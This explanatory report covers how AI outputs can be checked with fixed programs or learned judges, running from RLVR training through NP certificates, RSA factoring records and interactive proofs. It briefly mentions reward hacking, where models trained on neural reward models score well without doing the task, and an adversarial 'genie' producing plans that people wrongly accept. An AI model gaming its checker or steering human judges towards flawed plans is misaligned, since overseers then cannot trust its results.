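# Model-free and model-based verification of AI outputs: when correctness can be checked without trusting another learned model

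## What does it mean to check an output without trusting a learned model?

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether it is correct. The output might be an answer, a program, a proof or a schedule. A checker, or verifier, is any procedure that takes a task and a proposed output and accepts or rejects the output. Model-free verification reaches its verdict by applying a criterion stated in advance, without using a learned model. In model-based verification, a learned model decides or helps decide whether the output passes. A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data, like the large language models behind chat assistants.

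If a language model proposes x = 3 as a root of x³ − 4x − 15 = 0, a short program can check the answer by substituting it into the left side. The program accepts 3 because 27 − 12 − 15 = 0. It would reject 2.5, which gives −9.375. The check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at 3 or how good it usually is at algebra, because a root is any number that makes the left side zero, and the program computes that value directly.

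A second language model can also check the root. If it is given the equation and the proposed root and told to reply "yes" or "no", it will almost always reply correctly on an equation this easy. But the reason to believe the reply is then the model's record on other questions.

### Soundness, completeness and error rates

The precise vocabulary comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince an efficient verifier that a claim is true. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies it to learned models. A verifier is sound, with soundness error s, if it accepts any given wrong output with probability at most s, whatever the input and the prover. It is complete if some honest prover can always get it to accept the correct output. Both are worst-case properties, so soundness has to hold even against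 a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's specification.

If the root-checking program does exact arithmetic, its soundness error is zero. Its completeness depends on the form of the answers. A program that reads only decimal numbers cannot accept the positive root of x² − 2 = 0, because no finite decimal equals √2. In practice, completeness means accepting every correct output in the required form.

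When nobody can prove such properties, researchers measure error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one measurement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

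An error rate is measured on one collection of outputs, so a rate of zero there does not show that the checker is sound. The same survey mentions an audit of answer-checking software that found a configuration accepting off-by-one answers whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. A test set whose correct answers were all below 10,000 would not have exposed this error.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 10 are right. A checker that accepts all 10 and has a false acceptance rate of 2% will also accept about 20 wrong attempts, so about two thirds of what it accepts will be wrong.

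### Checkers as a source of training signal

Much of the current interest in checkers comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, a learned reward model predicts which responses people would prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on it. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a verification function. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes the difference as one between a learned judge and a program.

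In the common version of RLVR, the model samples a group of responses to one question, the checker gives each response a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm scores each response against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 responses pass, each passing response scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the group provides no training signal.

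*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. Its first model trained on rewards from answer matching and from running code against test cases, plus a reward for correct formatting, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the checker is meant to measure. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, where it had no program to use instead. The choice of checker matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the training algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

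### Why determinism is not the point

Predictability doesn't distinguish ordinary programs from neural networks, because a network with frozen parameters is a fixed procedure too. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used a small Llama model as a judge, had it always pick the most probable next token, and ran it on fixed hardware and software, which made its output almost deterministic. A judge like this will repeat its verdict on the same answer, even when the verdict is wrong.

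A checker can use randomness and still not require trust in a learned model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against J requirements by picking one uniformly at random and testing it. If the schedule violates any requirement, the check catches it with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements and 60 independent draws, a bad schedule passes every check with probability at most 0.95⁶⁰, a little under 5%, regardless of who or what wrote it.

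The distinction therefore depends on whether an argument, independent of any training data, shows that acceptance implies correctness, either always or except with a stated small probability. For the equation, that argument is the definition of a root; for the schedule, it is a count of requirements. For a learned judge, the usual evidence is accuracy on labelled examples, which supports a claim about similar examples but not about the output being checked. Amit and colleagues call the hand-written verifier the "anchor of trust", meaning a verifier whose soundness a human has proved from its specification. Zhang and colleagues would allow a learned checker in their protocol provided that its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover might use.

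Learning theory makes the difference fairly exact. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a learner that must pick a verifier from a finite class H, using examples of step-by-step reasoning with the first error marked. If the class contains a perfect verifier, then

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

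examples are enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε on new reasoning from the same source. For a million candidate verifiers and 1% for both ε and δ, that is about 1,840 examples, which is cheap. But the guarantee breaks as soon as someone uses the verifier in the obvious way. A model that hears "step 4 is wrong" will replace step 4 and try again until something passes. The repeated attempts give the verifier many chances to err, and the new attempts no longer come from the source that supplied the examples.

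Balcan and colleagues also study the stronger goal of a verifier that never accepts faulty reasoning and accepts most correct reasoning on most problems. Such a verifier can be learned in principle, but when the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow roughly in proportion to |H| rather than log |H|. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) finds a similar gap for verifiers that learn from a stream of cases. A learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject makes at most on the order of log |H| mistakes, but for some classes any learner that must never wrongly accept can be forced to make |H| − 1.

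Another approach is to train a network first and then prove something about it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) does this for small trained blocks that answer yes-or-no questions about pairs of people in a set of statements. Each of the 23 blocks that learned the task has a proof that it never answers yes when the right answer is no, and nine of these proofs have been checked in the proof language Lean. The procedure also rejected the five blocks that had failed to learn. One of those five was right on all 3,000 random test cases when left to run to the end, but wrong at the earlier step where its answer counts. A block with such a proof is still a learned model, but the reason to believe its "yes" is now the proof rather than the training. The proof takes the block's input as given, so how accurately the surrounding language model converts the text into that input still has to be measured.

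### Three kinds of fixed check

Some fixed checks, such as substituting a root into an equation or replaying a formal proof, need only the problem and the output. *ReSyn* (2026) uses such checks for training, pairing each question with a verifier program instead of a stored answer. These checks can also work on unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open mathematical problems, launched in July 2026, each with its own checking program. In the simplest cases, the program tests whether some integers satisfy a polynomial equation, which is quick even when finding those integers by brute force is hopeless.

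A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists, so Epoch AI's collection leans towards problems that ask for a construction. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that its programs could accept. It also allows some programs that test for strong numerical evidence without demanding a full proof. For example, factoring certain large integers within a time limit would strongly suggest that a new general method had been found, without proving that the method always works.

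Other checks compare the output with a reference answer known beforehand. Most mathematical RLVR works this way. The blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the reference "privileged information" because the checker cannot derive it from the problem and the solution alone. For example, if the answer to a contest question is 204, a program given only that number must either solve the question itself or have the answer key to confirm that it is right. The check is therefore only as reliable as the key, and new problems have no key. Training on questions with known answers can still produce a model that does well on questions without them, but this kind of check cannot detect when that has happened.

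A third approach is to test behaviour on a sample of inputs. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but in fact returns the last. It passes a test on the list 1, 2, 3 and fails on 3, 1, 2. If the test itself is right, the failure proves that the program is wrong, but the pass is only weak evidence that it is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the fact that passing every public test is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Tests can help with an unsolved problem, for instance by refuting a proposed algorithm on cases small enough to solve by brute force, but they can't establish that the algorithm is right on all the others. Only a check that needs nothing beyond the problem and the output can fully establish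 that a new solution is correct.

### Hard cases

Verification is still model-based when a language model grades responses against a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes judges that see only the question and the response from judges that also see a reference answer, and the latter are useful when deciding whether two expressions are equal takes some reasoning. The reference makes the judge's task much easier, but the model still decides whether the response matches, and no argument rules out the judge accepting a response for an irrelevant reason.

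Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried a mixed design in which hand-written rules first compare the answer with the answer key, and a language model checks the answer again only if the rules reject it. The combined checker is model-based because the model can turn a rejection into an acceptance. But an answer that the rules accept does not depend on the model, so it would be useful to record whether the rules or the model accepted each answer.

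Unit tests written by a model are harder to classify. Running them is mechanical, but a learned model chose what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A person can audit the tests, and the value of the audit depends on how it is done. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checking program for each of many theorems. The researchers found the source code slow to judge because the programs relied on shortcuts that are incomplete in theory. One of them instead judged 177 proposed counterexamples by hand, 101 that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and traced no error to a faulty program.

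That is reassuring, but it is the same type of evidence that supports a learned judge. A clean record on 101 randomly chosen acceptances is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault rate of about 3% among all acceptances. If someone had instead read a program and shown that it tests exactly what the theorem requires, it would no longer matter that a language model wrote the program.

The last case involves a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a formal language. Its kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof, uses no learned model. But if a language model translated the original question into the formal statement, the kernel's acceptance shows only that the proof establishes that statement, not that the statement matches the question. Checking the proof is model-free, while checking the translation is model-based until a competent person reads the statement.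 In one system that Gupta and Joshi cite, which automatically translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, only 84.5% of accepted answers were correct.

### A clash of terms

Papers on RLVR usually use "rule-based" for what this report calls "model-free", but the two terms don't match exactly. Huang and colleagues reserve "rule-based verifier" for hand-written rules that compare an answer with a key. *DeepSeek-R1* also counts running code against tests as a rule-based reward, while Gupta and Joshi treat execution as a separate category. All three use "model-based" for checks by a learned model.

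Research on automated planning uses "model-based" in nearly the opposite sense. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) recommends pairing language models with "external sound model-based verifiers". The model here is an explicit description of a domain: which actions exist, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. A checker can use it to step through a plan, confirm that each action is possible when its turn comes, and see whether the final state meets the goal. No learned model is involved, so this is model-free verification in this report's sense, though the description itself has to be correct.

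In reinforcement learning, "model" instead means an estimate of how the environment responds to actions and what rewards follow, and a model-free algorithm learns without building one. The algorithm used in most RLVR is model-free in this sense regardless of what supplies its rewards, so a "model-free" training run can depend on a model-based verifier.

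## Why can an answer be hard to find and cheap to check?

For many problems, finding an answer takes far more work than checking one. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Computer scientists study this gap through NP, a class of problems they define by how a checker works rather than by how anyone finds the answer.

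### Polynomial time and the class NP

Complexity theorists classify procedures by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, measured in symbols. A procedure runs in polynomial time if it never takes more than $c\,n^k$ steps on an input of length n, for some fixed c and k. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method runs in polynomial time because it takes about n² single-digit products. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial bound. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish n² steps in ten microseconds but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

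Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". The stand-in is rough because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but impractical, while 1.0001ⁿ is exponential but still below 3 at n = 10,000.

In the definition of NP, a problem is a yes-or-no question about an input x, such as whether a given sudoku has a solution. The problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time procedure V and a polynomial p such that:

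- for every x whose answer is yes, V(x, w) accepts some certificate w of length at most p(|x|), where |x| is the length of x;
- for every x whose answer is no, V(x, w) rejects every w.

The first condition is completeness, and the second is soundness with zero error. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that guesses the certificate and then checks it.

The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. If V rejects one certificate, another might still work.

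People usually want a solution and not just a "yes", but they can find one by asking yes-or-no questions. For example, 8051 is composite, so it has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. Someone could ask whether it has a factor between 2 and 45, then keep halving the range, and seven answers would be enough to find a factor. Dividing 8051 by the result confirms it, so the answers need not come from a trustworthy source.

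### Factoring

The number 8051 equals 83 × 97. Finding these factors by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, because 83 is the 23rd prime. Checking them takes one multiplication. The checker should also require both factors to be greater than 1, since otherwise 1 × 8051 would pass.

Showing that 83 and 97 are prime takes a separate check from the multiplication. Both have square roots below 10, so it is enough to divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and check that every division leaves a remainder. This method would take far too long for a 130-digit number, whose square root has 65 digits, but much faster tests exist. In the Miller–Rabin test, a composite number passes each random round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 40 independent rounds with probability below 10⁻²⁴. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test that uses no randomness. These tests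 can show that a number is composite without revealing any of its factors, so recognising primes can be easy even though factoring seems hard.

When the question is whether a number has a factor in a given range, its prime factors are a short certificate for "no" as well as for "yes". For example, 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82 because 8051 = 83 × 97, both factors are prime, and a number has only one prime factorisation.

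### Satisfiability

A satisfiability problem starts from a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$(a \lor b \lor c)\land(\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor d)\land(\lnot a \lor c \lor \lnot d)\land(a \lor \lnot c \lor d)\land(\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d)$$

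Each bracket is a clause, and a clause is true if at least one of its three entries is true. The certificate is an assignment, and the checker goes through the clauses one at a time:

| Clause | a, c, d true; b false | a, b, d true; c false |
|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b ∨ c | true, from a | true, from a |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ d | true, from ¬b | true, from d |
| ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬d | true, from c | **false** |
| a ∨ ¬c ∨ d | true, from a | true, from a |
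| ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d | true, from ¬b | true, from ¬c |

The first assignment proves that the formula is satisfiable. The second fails on the third clause, but that alone would not rule out the other 15 assignments.

For a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the checker looks up at most 3,600 entries, while there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments. If no assignment satisfies every clause, nobody knows a general way to prove this with a short certificate.

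In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin each showed that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but a program can check a proposed group by looking up just 44,850 pairs.

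### Why the source of a certificate is irrelevant

Nothing in V(x, w) refers to where w came from. Two factoring records from September 2026 show what this means in practice.

RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to recover two large primes from their product. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* describes how a team that included Nadia Heninger set a record in 2020 by factoring an 829-bit number. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits.

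Lu didn't explain how he had found the factor, beyond crediting "good old paper and pencil". In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Peter Hall reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, and presumed that he had sampled primes and tried them one by one. Lu's technical account, published six days later, contradicted both guesses. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary of that account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, and Cognition's Devin coding agents helped adapt open-source software to run it on graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000.

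Despite the confusion about the method during those six days, anyone could confirm that Lu's factor was right by dividing RSA-260 by it and getting a remainder of zero.

The second record, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), gives even less detail. It has one sentence saying that Weis factored the number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on 19 September, followed by the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors. A reader can start the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. This would catch most wrong factors, but only the full product confirms the factorization. Computing it by the school method takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

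Whether the factors are prime is again a separate question. RSA Security said it built each number from exactly two primes. If it did, any proper factor must be one of them. A primality test removes the need to trust the company on this. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as prime.

The certificates prove much less than the news stories about them claim. Multiplying Weis's factors doesn't show what part Claude played in finding them or how much the work cost, so readers have to rely on people's accounts for both. Knowing the factors of one number also doesn't help anyone factor the next. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about 2³⁴ times as much effort as RSA-260.

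### What P versus NP leaves open

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time with no certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can solve it without using the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

Most theorists expect that P ≠ NP, for fairly informal reasons listed in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): many people have looked for a fast satisfiability algorithm and failed, and such an algorithm would make every other problem in NP easy too. The first reason is weaker than it used to be, because failed searches also supported the belief that 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) needs about n² steps, and an AI-found algorithm refuted that belief in October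 2026. 3SUM never had the second kind of support, since there is no known counterpart of Cook and Levin's theorem for it.

Fortnow doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt a proof "is not far".

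Both posts were prompted by a run of AI-generated proofs, including two of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns two functions of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In general, the permanent is the determinant's sum of products with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant of an n × n matrix can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the permanent requires more than any polynomial number. Anthropic's lower bound is $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which is still far below exponential.

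This does not imply P ≠ NP, because the theorem covers computations that only add and multiply. An ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits and branch on what it finds. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The matching statement about ordinary circuits remains unproved, and even that statement would be weaker than the claim that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

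A proof that P ≠ NP would establish that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every satisfiability problem, but not that any particular formula is hard. For any single satisfiable formula, there is a very fast program that just prints a satisfying assignment, so the theorem could only be about infinite families of formulas and the worst cases in them. A formula of any length is easy if every clause contains a variable without a "not", because setting every variable to true satisfies it. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks that work fine on the problems people care about.

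Factoring also has easy cases. The square root of 8051 is just under 90, and 90² − 8051 = 49 = 7², so 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Fermat's trick replaces 23 divisions with one subtraction, and it works quickly on numbers of any size if their two factors are close enough together. The factors of RSA-260 differ by about 6 × 10¹²⁸, so the same method would need around 10¹²⁷ steps. There is no proof that factoring has to be as difficult as it appears (blog post *RSA numbers and factoring*, 2018). Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the general case is hard, because nobody has shown factoring to be NP-complete.

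Growth rates can also mislead in the other direction. The exponential-time hypothesis was the conjecture that satisfiability with three entries per clause takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial times

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

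The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, a major conjecture about difficulty. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's parameters that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold a formula that large, so the algorithm doesn't make any formula that people can write down easier to solve.

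Trust in a checked answer doesn't depend on whether the answer was hard to find. We can prove that a problem's answers are quick to check by exhibiting V, but the claim that they are hard to find is mostly conjecture. Even if P turned out to equal NP, multiplying 83 by 97 would still confirm that they are factors of 8051. Hardness matters only for deciding whether to use someone else's answer, since a person who can easily solve the problem doesn't need a certificate.

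### A genie for NP questions

The definition of NP assumes a precise question and a fixed procedure V, but most questions people want answered are imprecise and have no such procedure. Aaronson's *The NP genie* (2018) explores how far the idea extends by imagining a genie, more knowledgeable than anyone in history, that can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence. The evidence has to convince every competent person who examines it, "with no further need to trust the genie", and the answer has to fit into 1,000 characters. Aaronson calls questions that can be answered this way NP questions in the human sense, as opposed to the technical one.

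One of Aaronson's examples is the whereabouts of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Searching an ocean for a wreck is very expensive, but investigators given a pair of coordinates can send a ship there and match the wreckage to the aircraft. Another example is a sketch of a resolution of P versus NP. Experts would have to expand the sketch into a full proof before it could serve as a certificate. He says in the comments that there would then be a mechanical way to check whether they had succeeded, and proof checkers now do this.

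V can be hard to write down even when a question seems similar to these. Aaronson proposed asking for the location of the Ark of the Covenant, the chest that in the Bible holds the Ten Commandments. The commenter Ernest Davis objected that even someone who dug up the real Ark might have no way to verify what it was. The coordinates would lead to an old chest, and identifying it would still take judgement. After some looser suggestions from readers, Aaronson required anyone proposing a question to explain how to verify the answer, if it isn't obvious.

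Two mathematical questions can look alike but differ in how hard their answers are to check. Davis suggested asking for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis or to the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and a calculation with bounded error could confirm a zero where the hypothesis forbids one. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Aaronson replied that finding a counterexample to Riemann is a genuine NP question, but that a counterexample to Collatz might take extremely long to verify. If the sequence from some starting number kept growing, computing more terms would never prove that it doesn't come back down, so the number would need to come with a proof.

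Predicted lottery numbers can be checked with perfect reliability, but only after the draw, when the prediction is no longer useful. One reader wanted the next 83 sets of winning numbers, and another asked what evidence could convince anyone before the draw. Many predictions have this timing problem, including an AI system's forecast of a price or an election.

The most serious objection came from Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, who considered asking the genie for a plan to solve climate change. The genie would return a plan that people expect to work, which may not be one that does. Human judgement is therefore not a sound checker for such plans, and a genie that searches through every possible plan is well placed to find one that people wrongly accept. Stephens-Davidowitz suggested then asking the genie whether any argument would convince people the plan is bad. That would help in some cases,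 but he still suspected that an adversarial genie would be far more likely to bring about a dystopia than a utopia. His objection doesn't apply to the factoring example, because wrong factors cannot multiply to the original number.

Aaronson also takes the genie's silence to mean that no evidence exists. This works only because the thought experiment stipulates that the genie always finds evidence when there is some, and a person who relies on the silence is still trusting the genie. A real AI model can miss a satisfying assignment, so its failure to find one doesn't show that the formula has none. Running V can't settle the question, because there is no certificate to check.

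## What can be checked when no short certificate is known?

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but when a solver reports that no such assignment exists, no equally short proof is known in general. Route planning has the same problem. If a model proposes a 990-kilometre delivery tour, adding up the distances confirms its length, but the claim that no tour is shorter covers every other possible tour.

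The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one of them, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Most theorists expect that "yes" answers to some of these problems do not always have short certificates. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### Long proofs from solvers

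A solver can still justify the answer "unsatisfiable" if the certificate is allowed to be long. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, explain the standard format, DRAT, with this formula:

$$\begin{aligned}&(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c)\land(b\lor c\lor\lnot d)\land(\lnot b\lor\lnot c\lor d)\\ &\land(a\lor c\lor d)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot c\lor\lnot d)\land(\lnot a\lor b\lor d)\land(a\lor\lnot b\lor\lnot d)\end{aligned}$$

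The proof lists three clauses to add in order: ¬a, b, and the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The checker must confirm that no addition makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Adding ¬a is safe if any satisfying assignment with a true still works after a is switched to false. Only the three clauses that contain the literal a could become false. The clause a ∨ b ∨ ¬c would become false if b were false and c true. But with a and c true, the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d makes d false, and then ¬a ∨ b ∨ d fails, so no satisfying assignment has a and c true and b false. A similar argument works for the other two clauses.

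Now a is false. If b were false too, the first clause would make c false, b ∨ c ∨ ¬d would make d false, and a ∨ c ∨ d would fail. So b is true. Then a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d makes d false, a ∨ c ∨ d makes c true, and ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d fails. No possible assignment remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The checker only fills in values that a clause forces, and it runs in at most cubic time.

Proofs in this format can be very long. Heule and colleagues used it to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They gave each number a variable and each triple two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Proving that none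 exists took about two days on 800 processor cores, with the problem split into a million cases, and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Anyone can rebuild the proof from a compressed 68-gigabyte version.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, using a checker that had been formally proved correct. Solving the million cases again took 508 processor-days, converting the output to a more detailed format took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The check removed the need to trust the solver, a large program full of optimisations, but it still assumed that the formula correctly expressed the colouring problem.

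### Freivalds' test

Randomness can greatly reduce the computation that some checks need. Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and claims it is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The schoolbook check computes AB, which takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead picks a column r of n random bits and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. The test requires three matrix-vector products (*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, 2017). For n = 1,000, that is about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook check.

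*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short argument that a wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry e in some column j. With every other bit of r fixed, switching the jth bit from 0 to 1 changes the product of e's row with r by exactly e, so the product can be zero for at most one of the two settings. In Chen's example, the row is (1, −1), so the check misses the error when r is (0, 0) or (1, 1) and catches it when r is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

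Rounds with fresh random bits are independent, so 20 rounds leave an error chance of at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion.

The bound fails if whoever supplies C can predict r. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 1) could submit a C whose errors cancel in each row. Fixed checksums have this weakness even without an adversary. *Gaussian Variant* compares Freivalds' test with an older fault-detection scheme that uses fixed checksums and misses infinitely many error patterns even for 2 × 2 matrices. For instance, adding 1 to both entries on one diagonal and subtracting 1 from both on the other leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

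Drawing the random values from a wider range makes each round less likely to miss an error. *Maverick* (2026), which concerns outsourced language-model inference, uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so one round misses an error with probability at most 1/p. It also notes that checking the product of a matrix and a single vector this way takes as much computation as calculating the product.

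Freivalds' test takes about n² steps but relies on randomness. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reported that researchers had cut the random bits to about log n but had not found a deterministic version. Chen has now shown that, for exact arithmetic on real numbers, a deterministic check that is right on every input has the same exponent as matrix multiplication. OpenAI put that exponent at 9/4 in autumn 2026. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) covers the algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) covers the matching lower bound, which OpenAI released in a preprint with a partial machine-checked proof. If that bound holds, such a check needs at least on the order of n^(9/4) steps, so it cannot be as fast as Freivalds' test.

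### Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs

An NP certificate is a single message. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks the prover unpredictable questions, which greatly extends what it can check. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation recounts Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE includes unsatisfiability, so a verifier can be convinced that a formula has no satisfying assignment without reading a 200-terabyte file.

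A tiny example shows how. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b is unsatisfiable. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others:

$$g(a,b) = (a+b-ab)(1-a)(1-b)$$

The prover claims that the four values of g at 0s and 1s add up to zero.

1. The prover sends the sum over b as a polynomial in a, which is a − a². The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed 0.
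2. The verifier picks a random value, say a = 5, where the polynomial equals −20. The prover now has to justify −20.
3. The prover sends g(5, b) = −20 + 36b − 16b². Its values at 0 and 1 are −20 and 0, which add up to −20 as required.
4. The verifier picks b = 7, gets −552 from the prover's polynomial, and computes g(5, 7) from the formula itself. That is also −552, so it accepts.

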